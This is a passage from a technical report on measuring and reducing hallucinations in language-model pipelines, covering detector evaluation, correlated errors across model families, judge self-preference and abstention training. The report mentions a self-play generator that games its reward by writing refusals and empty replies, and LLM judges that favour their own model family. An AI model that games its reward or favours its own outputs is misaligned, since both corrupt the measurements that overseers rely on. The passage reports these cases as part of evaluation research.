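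Suppose the detector flags 20% of the mitigated model's answers, and people find hallucinations in 80 of 100 flagged answers and 6 of 150 passed ones. The estimated hallucination rate is 16% + 3.2% = 19.2%. The margin of error is about 3 points, compared with about 5 for 250 answers drawn at random. The detector's estimated recall on the mitigated model is 83%, but because only 6 hallucinations were found among the passed answers, it could be between about 70% and 92%.

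5. In a comparison, sort the prompts by the detector's verdicts on both versions and take labels from all four groups, weighting each by its real size. The most important group is the one that the detector flagged before and passed after, because the claimed improvement is there. People can see whether those answers are now right, or only vaguer or differently worded.

6. Calculate r, f and J for each version from that version's own labels, and publish them with the raw rates. If r or f has clearly changed, use PPI++ with separate labels for each version, or the human labels alone. For the interval, resample whole prompts so that the two answers to a prompt stay together, and resample the labelled answers too.

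7. Record what the answers contain as well as what is wrong with them: their length, the number of supported claims, the share of expected facts that appear, how much text is copied, and how often the model refuses. Counts like these exposed the shortcuts in Pham and colleagues' experiments. A blind comparison of whole answers, in which people say which version they would rather have received, can catch losses that the counts miss.

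## One model family or several

An evaluator that wasn't used to build a system can still miss the same errors as the system's detector, for instance because both come from the same base model. A detector can miss the generator's errors for the same reason. The usual precaution is to use models from different families, but this has drawbacks and often helps less than people expect.

### Four kinds of overlap

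Two components of a pipeline can overlap in four ways:

- The same model does both jobs. In Chain-of-Verification, the generator answers the questions that test its own draft. In the Leiden repair experiment, Qwen-2.5-32B verified the claims and later judged the repaired answers.
- Both components start from the same base model and differ only in their later training.
- One developer made both models, probably with overlapping data and similar methods. In the cardiology pipeline, GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and GPT-4.1-mini verified them.
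- Both learned from the same teacher, a model that wrote or labelled their training data. A related case is a teacher that labels the detector's training data and later scores the finished system.

Using a detector from a different model family than the generator avoids the first overlap and perhaps the next two, but not necessarily the last. RAG-HAT paired a Llama detector with a Qwen generator, but both were trained on text written by GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo tended to miss some kind of error, both models could have learned to miss it too, although human labels for the detector's verdicts would have limited this.

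Training a detector on a teacher model's output can also bring back an overlap between model families that the builder tried to avoid. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison a detector called FaithLens, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B but was trained on explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2. If a builder pairs FaithLens with a DeepSeek generator to get a second family, the detector has still learned partly from the generator's family.

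### What one family offers

Some detectors have to share a model with the generator. A probe reads a model's activations, and in the CHORD experiments, probes trained on one model scored close to chance on another. A probe on the generator also adds very little compute, since the generator computes the activations anyway. A team that hosts its own models can save memory by prompting the generator to check answers instead of loading a second model.

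A model's activations may also be better than an outside check for choosing its training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared the two methods on three models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten answers about each of several thousand people, and software split the answers into single claims. One filter kept claims that MiniCheck, an entailment checker, rated as supported by the person's Wikipedia page. The other kept claims that a probe on the model's activations rated as true. A language model combined the remaining claims into new answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on them. They kept the number of claims equal across methods because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors.

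The table gives the percentage of claims that MiniCheck found supported when the models then wrote about other people.

| Fine-tuning data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Text from Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own answers, filtered by MiniCheck | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own answers, filtered by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

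The probe's selection worked best even though it contained more claims that MiniCheck rejected. The researchers suggest that training a model on unfamiliar claims, even true ones, teaches it to make claims about things it hasn't learned. In line with this, the probe's advantage was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in a large collection of web text.

Here too, training and evaluation overlap, because MiniCheck labelled the probes' training claims and also scored the final answers. This weakens the comparison with the untrained models. It is less of a problem when comparing filters, because the other filter was MiniCheck itself and it still did worse. A bigger concern is that the claims only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those only MiniCheck accepted, so some of the gain may come from vaguer writing. All the fine-tuned models also produced much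 less content. Mistral went from 63 claims per answer to about 10, and it declined to answer 29% of the time, up from 1%.

### Training a detector against its own base model

Yang and colleagues use one base model for both roles on purpose. Their generator learns to write hallucinations that the detector finds hard to catch, and the detector then trains on them. The method has four steps:

1. They fine-tune the base model as a detector on RAGTruth.
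2. They prompt another copy of the base model to give unsupported answers to questions that come with documents, and the detector examines each answer ten times. The generator's reward is the share of those ten attempts that miss the hallucination. If all ten miss it, the reward is zero, since a detector can't learn much from an error it never catches.
3. They freeze the trained generator and collect its hallucinations, then add an equal number of answers that the base model wrote with instructions to keep to the documents.
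4. The detector trains on this mixture with reinforcement learning and earns a reward for each correct verdict. The cycle can then start again.

The generator can easily earn a high reward by writing a correct answer, which the detector will rarely flag. That answer then enters the detector's training data with the wrong label. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues reward the generator only if its answer leaves out the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the documents. When they added these two conditions, the generator switched to refusals and empty replies, which meet the first condition without claiming anything false. Refusals and empty replies now lose a full point.

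These guards seem to matter a great deal, though the check was tiny. Without the two conditions, the generator earned an average reward of 1.0 even though none of ten sampled answers contained a hallucination. With all the guards in place, nine of ten contained one. The rules still aren't perfect, because an answer can leave out the expected fact even though everything it says is fully supported.

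The gains are modest for detectors that already had good training data. On RAGTruth, one cycle raised the average F1 of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9 to 80.5 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 77.3 to 78.4. A Qwen detector that writes out its reasoning reached 74.3 after three cycles, compared with 70.1 after reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's labels alone. Prompted GPT-4o scored 74.5. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven test sets, two cycles raised Qwen3-4B from 82.5 to 84.4, still below FaithLens at 86.4. Keeping the generator fixed worked almost as well in the first cycle (83.3) but lowered the score to 73.6 in the second, probably because the detector had little left to learn from the same kinds of error.

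So a shared base model doesn't prevent a detector from improving. But the generator in this experiment is a training tool that nobody would deploy, and RAGTruth's test answers come from GPT, Llama 2 and Mistral models. The results therefore don't show whether the Qwen detector would miss the errors that an ordinary Qwen generator makes.

### Models often make the same mistakes

The best evidence that different models may share errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 open models on a leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42%,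 compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that give the same correct answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

This distorts scores when a model's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, a generator answers 60% correctly, and both are right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge marks 9% of the generator's answers correct on top of the 55%, so the generator scores 64% when its true accuracy is 60%. If they matched in only a third of those cases, as expected by chance with three wrong options, the generator would score 60%. Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models weaker than the judge, and it was often larger for models from the judge's own developer.

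The judge scores models stronger than itself too low, because it marks them wrong on questions that they get right and it gets wrong. If mitigation raised the accuracy of the generator in the example from 60% to 90%, and the generator and judge were then both right on 77% of questions, the generator's measured score would rise only from 64% to about 81%.

Shared origins explain part of the agreement. On the larger leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company, and a further 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often there, so the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies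 built them. Public information about a model's origins can also be incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

A model may judge errors less accurately when it could not have fixed them itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had Qwen3-8B revise each answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment about the problem and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision with the comment had fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to pick the better revision. Gemini picked the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without the comment, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with the comment.

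That gap is a reason to be wary of using one model as both generator and detector. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the same model for both, since the errors in the second group may be harder for any model to spot.

### Do judges favour their relatives?

A judge that favours answers from its own model family has a different problem from one that shares the family's mistakes, because it could favour an answer even when it can detect the error. This bias is hard to measure because the family's answers may deserve their high scores.

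Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for answer quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts. Three people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models then rated the answers too. The researchers estimated how much higher a judge scored its own answers, and those of other models in its family, than other answers that people had rated equally good. GPT and Claude judges favoured their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly for unfaithfulness to the source.

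The effects were small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by about 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, though the gap between those two models was about the same size. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers more on factual correctness than on most other qualities, which is a concern for hallucination detection. All nine models have long been superseded.

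Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from all four open model families they tested (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) favoured their own family. The judges compared pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. Because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, the study compared how often different judges picked the same family. Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges gave it. The figure was 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average over the four was 6.7. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge picks its own family than others, doesn't account for these differences in answer quality and gave 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi.

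Controlling for quality, as measured by human preferences, did not reduce the family effect. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced it by 61%. On average, judges gave tokens in related models' answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. If it does, GPT judges may also favor a generator from another family that was trained on GPT-written answers.

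The two studies report conflicting results for Llama, but they used different versions of it, and one collected ratings while the other collected choices between two answers. Neither measured hallucination specifically. In the later study, the order of the answers affected the judges' choices far more than model family did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs.

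Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, argue that much of a model's preference for its own answers is deserved. They used tasks with checkable answers and looked at questions where exactly one of two answers was right. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. Across eleven judges, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately.

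That result is reassuring for ranking models, but much less so for finding errors. When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer is seldom the wrong one. As a detector of its own mistakes, though, it would have had a recall of at most 14%, even when shown the correct answer. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict made them considerably less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, and models trained for long reasoning did best.

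### Two checkers with correlated misses

Adding a second checker helps only with the errors that it catches and the first one misses. Let m be the share of hallucinations that each checker misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

share that both miss = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 20% of hallucinations and their misses are independent, both checkers miss the same 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that overlap rises to 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%. The second checker then catches 40% of the first one's misses instead of 80%.

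Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general form for checkers that miss different shares, m₁ and m₂:

share that both miss = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

The next table applies it to a first checker that misses 20%. The correlations of 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

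| Second checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 (different families) | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 (same family) | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 8.0% |

Changing the family reduces joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. A second checker from the same family that misses half as many errors reduces them to 6.3%, and it still does slightly better than changing the family if the correlation rises to 0.5. It is therefore usually better to look for accuracy first, unless the candidates are about equally accurate.

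Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims from five datasets, using probes to read whether each model judged a claim true. With one type of probe, 9.8% of the false claims were accepted by both models in a pair from the same family, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters much more than whether the models are related.

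These probes judged fixed claims, and a written verdict on another model's answer may behave differently. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more when one model checks text that another has written. In their tests, both models' written verdicts accepted the same 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less alike. The models still shared errors when they had a text to read. On RTE, which tests whether a statement follows from a passage, both models' written verdicts accepted the same 20.7% of false statements.

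A second checker also adds false alarms if the system acts on a flag from either one. In the earlier example with 20 bad answers in 1,000, one detector caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged 98 sound answers. Two independent checkers with the same error rates would catch about 19 and wrongly flag 186. That is more than 25 extra false alarms for each extra hallucination caught.

### Cross-model checking in FINCH-ZK

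*FINCH-ZK*, a system from Amazon, uses several models at once. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, designed it for cases where there is no source text to check against. It works in three stages:

1. Several models answer ten reworded versions of the user's question.
2. A judge compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the ten samples and labels it as accurate, contradicted or neutral. The average of the labels gives the sentence a score.
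3. Another model rewrites the doubtful sentences, using the judge's explanation of what is wrong. It then revises the whole answer with the samples as a guide.

When a generator repeats a false date in all its samples, a different model may contradict it, and the judge can then detect the conflict.

Goel and colleagues tested what the other models contribute by drawing all ten samples from Claude 4 Sonnet. Detection was slightly worse on FELM, a set of answers with human labels. Answer-level F1 fell from 65.1 to 62.0, mostly because of lower precision, and sentence-level F1 fell from 49.2 to 48.5.

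The repair test used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the original answers. The first column of figures shows the share of answers with the right multiple-choice option. The other two show the share that a language-model judge accepted as fully accurate, first with GPQA's explanations as a reference and then with FINCH-ZK's detection method.

| Version | Right option | Judge with reference | FINCH-ZK's judge |
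|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet without repair | 71.7% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| Repair, samples from Claude 4 Sonnet only | 71.7% | 57.6% | 74.2% |
| Repair, samples from several models | 75.8% | 59.1% | 80.3% |
| The same, with weaker models added | 72.7% | 56.1% | 75.3% |
| The same, with a stronger model added | 75.8% | 56.1% | 76.3% |

With samples from one model, repair didn't improve the choice of option. With samples from several models, it gained 4.1 points, but that is only eight questions, and adding weaker models lost six of them. The benefit of using several models was 6.1 points when scored by the system's own judge, but only 1.5 points when scored by the judge with a reference. The larger figure is partly circular, since the system rewrote the answers to satisfy the same kind of check.

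Even the judge with a reference seems unreliable. When Llama 4 Maverick did the rewriting instead of Claude, this judge rated 90.4% of the answers fully accurate, but only 74.8% had the right option. Unless the software failed to read some of the options, the judge accepted at least 31 answers with the wrong option.

In a separate blind test, annotators preferred the repaired answer for 42 of 50 everyday questions. The repaired answers were also 50% longer, and the annotators praised their completeness as well as their accuracy. The study did not include repairs based on a single model, so we can't tell from it what the extra models added.

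Detection and repair with ten samples cost 40 times as much as the original answer and took 3.4 times as long. Using three samples reduced the cost to 16 times that of the original answer, but the share of correct options fell to 69.7%, slightly below the share without repair.

### Assigning families to the three roles

The evidence supports a stricter rule on model family for the evaluator than for the detector. A detector related to the generator may catch fewer errors, but a good evaluation will reveal that. If the evaluator is also related to the generator, the missed errors may never show up in the results.

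1. List the model, base model, developer and teacher for every component, including the models that split answers into claims, rewrite them or label training data. Treat an undisclosed teacher as a possible overlap.

2. Choose the detector by its recall and false alarm rate on the generator's own answers. A relative is acceptable if it wins that test, and a probe has to read the generator's activations anyway.

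3. Avoid having the generator check its answers from memory. If it has to do the checking, give it a source text, hide its draft where possible, and let it reason before the verdict.

4. Before adding a second checker, run both on the same labelled hallucinations and count the ones that both miss. With 100 hallucinations and a miss rate of 20% each, independent checkers would both miss about 4, and checkers with a correlation of 0.5 about 12. A sample of that size can usually tell those two cases apart, but it can't distinguish a correlation of 0.26 from one of 0.36.

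5. Pick an evaluator that has none of the four overlaps with either the generator or the detector. When comparing two generators, also make sure that it isn't related to only one of them. If the generator trained on answers that another model wrote or corrected, rule out that model's family as well.

6. If no single evaluator qualifies, use judges from several families and publish each one's result separately, since they can disagree as widely as the three in the Leiden experiment did. For judges that compare pairs of answers, run each pair in both orders.

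7. Have people label some of the answers that every model accepted, because agreement between models can't reveal an error that they all share. Where labels are scarce, a consistency test from Gorbett and colleagues gives a minimum. Present each claim together with its opposite, for instance one statement that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is more. If two models both accept both statements, they share at least one error. The test can't catch models that accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a low count doesn't mean that the models are right.

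## Comparing a pipeline with a single-stage system

A pipeline with a well-chosen detector still has to outperform a generator that answers alone. Developers can improve such a generator in three main ways. They can instruct it to keep to retrieved passages, train it to favor factual answers, or train it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

### Retrieval with a grounding prompt

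The least demanding method is to instruct the model in the prompt, which needs no training. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions, using ten retrieved passages for each. Their prompt told the model to use only those passages, cite one for every claim, add nothing else, and report insufficient evidence if the passages didn't contain the answer. They kept the prompt fixed while they compared five retrieval methods, and they also ran the system without passages. The table shows three of the five retrieval methods, with all scores between 0 and 1.

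| Retrieval | Passages relevant to the question | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | 0.809 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Vector search, then reranking of passages | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Several rewordings of the question | 0.671 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The run without passages has the best faithfulness score, 0.978, but this is an artifact of the metric. The metric lowers the score when a claim contradicts the passages, which cannot happen when there are none. The faithfulness scores alone would therefore wrongly suggest that retrieval causes hallucinations. The relevancy score shows that the answers without passages were mostly useless.

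The same weakness affects the other faithfulness scores. An invented detail doesn't contradict the passages if they never mention it, so a system that scores 0.90 may still produce many statements that RAGTruth's annotators would have marked as hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own answers. Bal and Puhan credit the prompt with keeping faithfulness near 0.90 even when a third of the passages were irrelevant, but they never ran the system without it, so the prompt's effect is unknown.

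Plain vector search is still the baseline to build first. Its average over four metrics came within 0.005 of the best method's, and the whole experiment cost about $11.

### Preference training on factual answers

Ordinary preference training can make hallucination worse, because people and judge models sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, adapted DPO to prevent this. In their method, F-DPO, GPT-4o-mini first labels both answers in each pair as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, the software swaps them. For every pair with one answer of each kind, the loss becomes

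loss = −log σ( β·(m − λ) ),

where m measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the factual answer than that of the hallucinated one. With λ = 0 this is ordinary DPO. The researchers used λ = 100, which keeps the loss high until the model favours the factual answer by a wide margin.

The F-DPO study trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 45,000 pairs. On the study's own test set, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4% with F-DPO and to 30.2% with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO raised the rate for five of the seven models, while F-DPO raised it only for Gemma 2 2B.

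On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the hallucination rate after F-DPO was lower than the original model's for four of the seven models, and lower than after ordinary DPO for six, though most of the differences were small. Qwen3-8B improved on neither comparison, and its rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24. It had few errors to remove, but a fivefold reduction on one test set doesn't guarantee any reduction on another.

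GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers and also scored the results, so the measurement is partly circular. Its factuality scores also reflect more than factual accuracy, since it gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that agreed to write a guide to breaking an agency's encryption and 9 to an answer that refused. Some of the measured drop in hallucination may therefore come from the trained model refusing harmful requests more often. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, a more independent test, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%. Those questions test whether a model can recognise a true answer, which is easier than writing one.

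### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A verifier compares each answer with a known correct one during training, and the finished model runs without the verifier.

With only two rewards, a model that abstains scores as badly as one that gets the answer wrong, so it may as well guess. With three, a guess that is right with probability q has an expected reward of

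q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is better than abstaining only if q is above one half. A developer who sets the penalty for a wrong answer at c instead of 1 moves that threshold to c/(1 + c).

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each.

| System | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, no training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
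| Retrieval, no training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Retrieval, fine-tuned on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Retrieval, two rewards | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Retrieval, three rewards (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Retrieval alone hardly reduced the share of wrong answers. The model answered more questions and got more of them right, but it kept guessing at the rest. TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and gave more right ones than the untrained model. Compared with the two-reward version, its share of right answers was 3.7 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower.

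Wei and colleagues scored the answers with judges from three model families, which put the share of wrong answers between 18.2% and 20.2%. These judges had the correct answers, so their task was much easier than ordinary hallucination detection. The method's main limit is that it suits short questions with one known answer, but not long summaries or medical advice, which have no single answer to compare with.

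The verifier also has to be good. When the researchers replaced it with a simple matching rule, the trained model had a hallucination rate of only 3.6%, but it abstained on nearly every question and got almost none right.

### What a second stage adds and what it costs

A detector that runs when the model answers leaves a record of the errors it finds, unlike a generator trained to avoid hallucinations. For example, HaluGate is a detection system from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. Suppose a database lookup shows that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model writes 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate adds the two wrong figures to the response as header fields, along with a severity label. The developer can then show a warning, send the answer to a person for review, or block it.

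HaluGate runs three small models. One decides whether the question needs checking, one marks unsupported words, and one tests whether each marked span contradicts the source. The vLLM project reports a total delay of 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile, but both totals are sums of the components' figures. Adding 99th percentiles doesn't give the 99th percentile of the whole, so the second total is at best an estimate. The project also reports that detection alone slows from about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of context to 365 with 16,000.

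Even so, these delays are much shorter than the time it takes to write an answer, which is typically 5 to 30 seconds according to vLLM. Losing streaming delays the user far more. A server sends headers before the text, so it has to hold back the whole answer until the check is finished, and a user who could have started reading at once waits the full 5 to 30 seconds. A system can instead stream the answer and add a warning at the end, but by then the user may have read the error and acted on it.

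Other pipelines need far more computation. FINCH-ZK uses up to 40 times as much as generating the original answer. Someone also has to maintain the second stage. HaluGate has three models and three thresholds, and each needs retesting when the generator changes. Its word-level detector has an F1 of 59% and misses nearly half of the hallucinations.

A second stage can also break without anyone noticing. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studies Theoria, a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of justified steps and delivers it only if language-model judges accept every step. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 12 crashed. Of the other 88, 52 failed because the software never produced a valid chain, so no judge saw them. From outside, these failures look the same as the system declining to answer out of caution.

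The record a pipeline leaves can also be wrong. When another language model audited 105 chains that Theoria had accepted, it rejected 34, including 25 that ended in the right answer. No human checked these verdicts, but they are a reason not to treat an accepted chain as a proof.

### Comparing like with like

#### The same generator, prompt and tools

A finished pipeline usually differs from its baseline in several ways. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) separated these differences for Leni, a commercial AI analyst built by the company he runs. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 alone succeeded 80.25% of the time. With Leni's prompt and tools, but no external check, the success rate was 89.75%. Adding a verification loop raised it to 91.25%. Verification therefore contributed 1.5 points of the 11-point gain, and comparing only the first and last systems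 could overstate its effect.

The loop recalculates the saved workbook with separate software, has a small trained model compare the results with the task, and sends any problem back to Claude. It flagged 8 of the 40 faulty workbooks and none of the 357 sound ones, and Claude repaired 6 of the 8. Dastidar also gives the condition for such a loop to help. In the notation used earlier for repair, it is

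p·r·k > (1 − p)·f·h.

The left side is the share of answers that the loop fixes, and the right side is the share that it spoils. Here p is about 0.10, recall r is 0.20 and the fix rate k is 0.75, so the loop fixes 1.5% of the answers. No false alarms were observed, so the right side is zero. Even if the false alarm rate f were 1%, about the highest value consistent with the data, and every false alarm ruined a sound workbook, the right side would be only 0.9%.

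The 9.5 points for the prompt and tools are less certain, because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard run with a three-line prompt. The study also has no baseline that uses the same amount of computation for extra attempts, and it does not report how much delay the loop adds.

#### The same amount of computation

A pipeline that makes seven model calls should be compared with a single-stage system that is also allowed seven. The usual way to use those calls without a detector is to take a majority vote over several answers.

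Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, used this baseline to test methods in which a model plans, criticises or rewrites its own work. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the test was 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The procedure is easy to copy:

1. Count every token that a method generates, including critiques and checks that the user never sees.
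2. Generate 16 independent answers to each question.
3. Draw smaller groups from those 16 at random, take the majority answer in each, and record its accuracy and cost. This gives a curve of accuracy against cost.
4. Compare each method with the point on the curve that has the same cost, question by question.

No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method reliably lost to it. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods that rewrote answers were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind. Reflexion, a multi-step method, uses the model's assessment of its own answer to determine whether to try again. The smallest model labelled all its answers correct and never retried, so with that model Reflexion was effectively a single-stage method.

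These models checked their own work with no new information, which is the hardest case for a second stage. Voting also works best on short answers that software can match exactly and is harder to apply to summaries.

Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison for Theoria, a pipeline that can decline to answer. On 100 science questions from GPQA, Theoria generated 8.5 times as many tokens as a single answer. They therefore compared it with a baseline that sampled eight answers from the same solver and returned the most common one only if enough of the eight agreed.

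| System | Right | Withheld | Share of delivered answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.3% | None | 56.3% |
| Eight answers with an agreement threshold | 29.0% | 65.0% | 82.9% |
| Theoria, average of three runs | 30.7% | 65.0% | 87.6% |

The Theoria pipeline appears to gain 31 points of precision over a single answer. It gains only 4.8 points over a baseline with the same budget for generated text, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +18.5. The pipeline may be better, but 100 questions are too few to tell. This comparison also doesn't account for the text each system reads, and Theoria reads far more than the baseline. Voting over thirty answers, which used about 1.6 times Theoria's total tokens, delivered answers to 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were right.

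#### Every question, and an evaluator with no stake

The results should cover the answers to every question users asked, not only the flagged answers. They should also count withheld answers and crashes, each in a separate column. The TruthRL model that abstained on nearly every question would win any comparison that counted only wrong answers.

The evaluator must be independent of both systems, which rules out the pipeline's detector and also any detector that the single-stage generator learned from.

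*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also recommends testing for damage to unrelated abilities. Some single-stage studies do this. TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 84.6%, while F-DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's helpfulness score on AlpacaEval from 8.21 to 8.00.

### Usefulness against error

Suppose a team runs two systems on the same 1,000 questions. System A is single-stage and always answers. Pipeline B uses the same generator but withholds the answers that its detector flags.

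| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 880 | 120 | 0 |
| Pipeline B | 790 | 60 | 150 |

B halves the number of wrong answers, which would make a good headline. It also withholds 90 answers that were right. Let a right answer be worth 1 point, a withheld one 0, and let a wrong answer cost c points. A then scores 880 − 120c and B scores 790 − 60c, so B is better only if

60c > 90, or c > 1.5.

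A wrong answer may do less harm than that in a quiz app, but it does far more in a system that gives drug doses, where B is clearly the better choice.

For any pipeline that withholds whatever it flags, the break-even cost depends only on the detector's precision:

break-even c = (1 − precision) / precision.

B's detector has a precision of 40%, since 60 of the 150 withheld answers were wrong. The earlier detector, used on a generator that rarely hallucinates, has a precision of 14%, so withholding the answers it flags helps overall only if a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

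The break-even value of c, 1.5, is based on 90 and 60 answers, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.1. Withholding an answer may also lose points, perhaps because a member of staff has to look it up. If each withheld answer loses w points, B scores higher only when c > 1.5 + 2.5w. At w = 0.2, the threshold rises to 2.

A bigger problem with this comparison is that A had no way to withhold answers. Suppose A could use its own confidence to withhold 150 answers, 65 of which were wrong. It would then deliver 795 right answers and 55 wrong ones, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than B, without using a detector.

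Yona and colleagues ask researchers to plot the whole curve of usefulness against error instead of reporting one point on it. A method is an improvement if it keeps more correct answers at the same error rate. Otherwise, it may only have reduced errors by refusing more often, a trade-off that was already available without it.

TruthRL gives three points on such a curve. Wei and colleagues trained the model with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining, with no penalty, and with a bonus of 0.5. Removing the penalty cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% and lowered right answers by only 1.1 points, which is worthwhile at almost any value of c. Adding the bonus cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points but reduced right answers by 6.1 points, so it is worthwhile only if c is above about 1.7.

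#### The price of a low error rate

Yona and colleagues argue that removing errors by abstaining usually means discarding many right answers too, because models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time, with confidence scores that are well calibrated but have an AUROC of only 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. Calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

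The next table converts their results to 1,000 questions, counting the 5% among delivered answers, and adds the break-even cost.

| AUROC of the confidence score | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 750 | 250 | 0 | |
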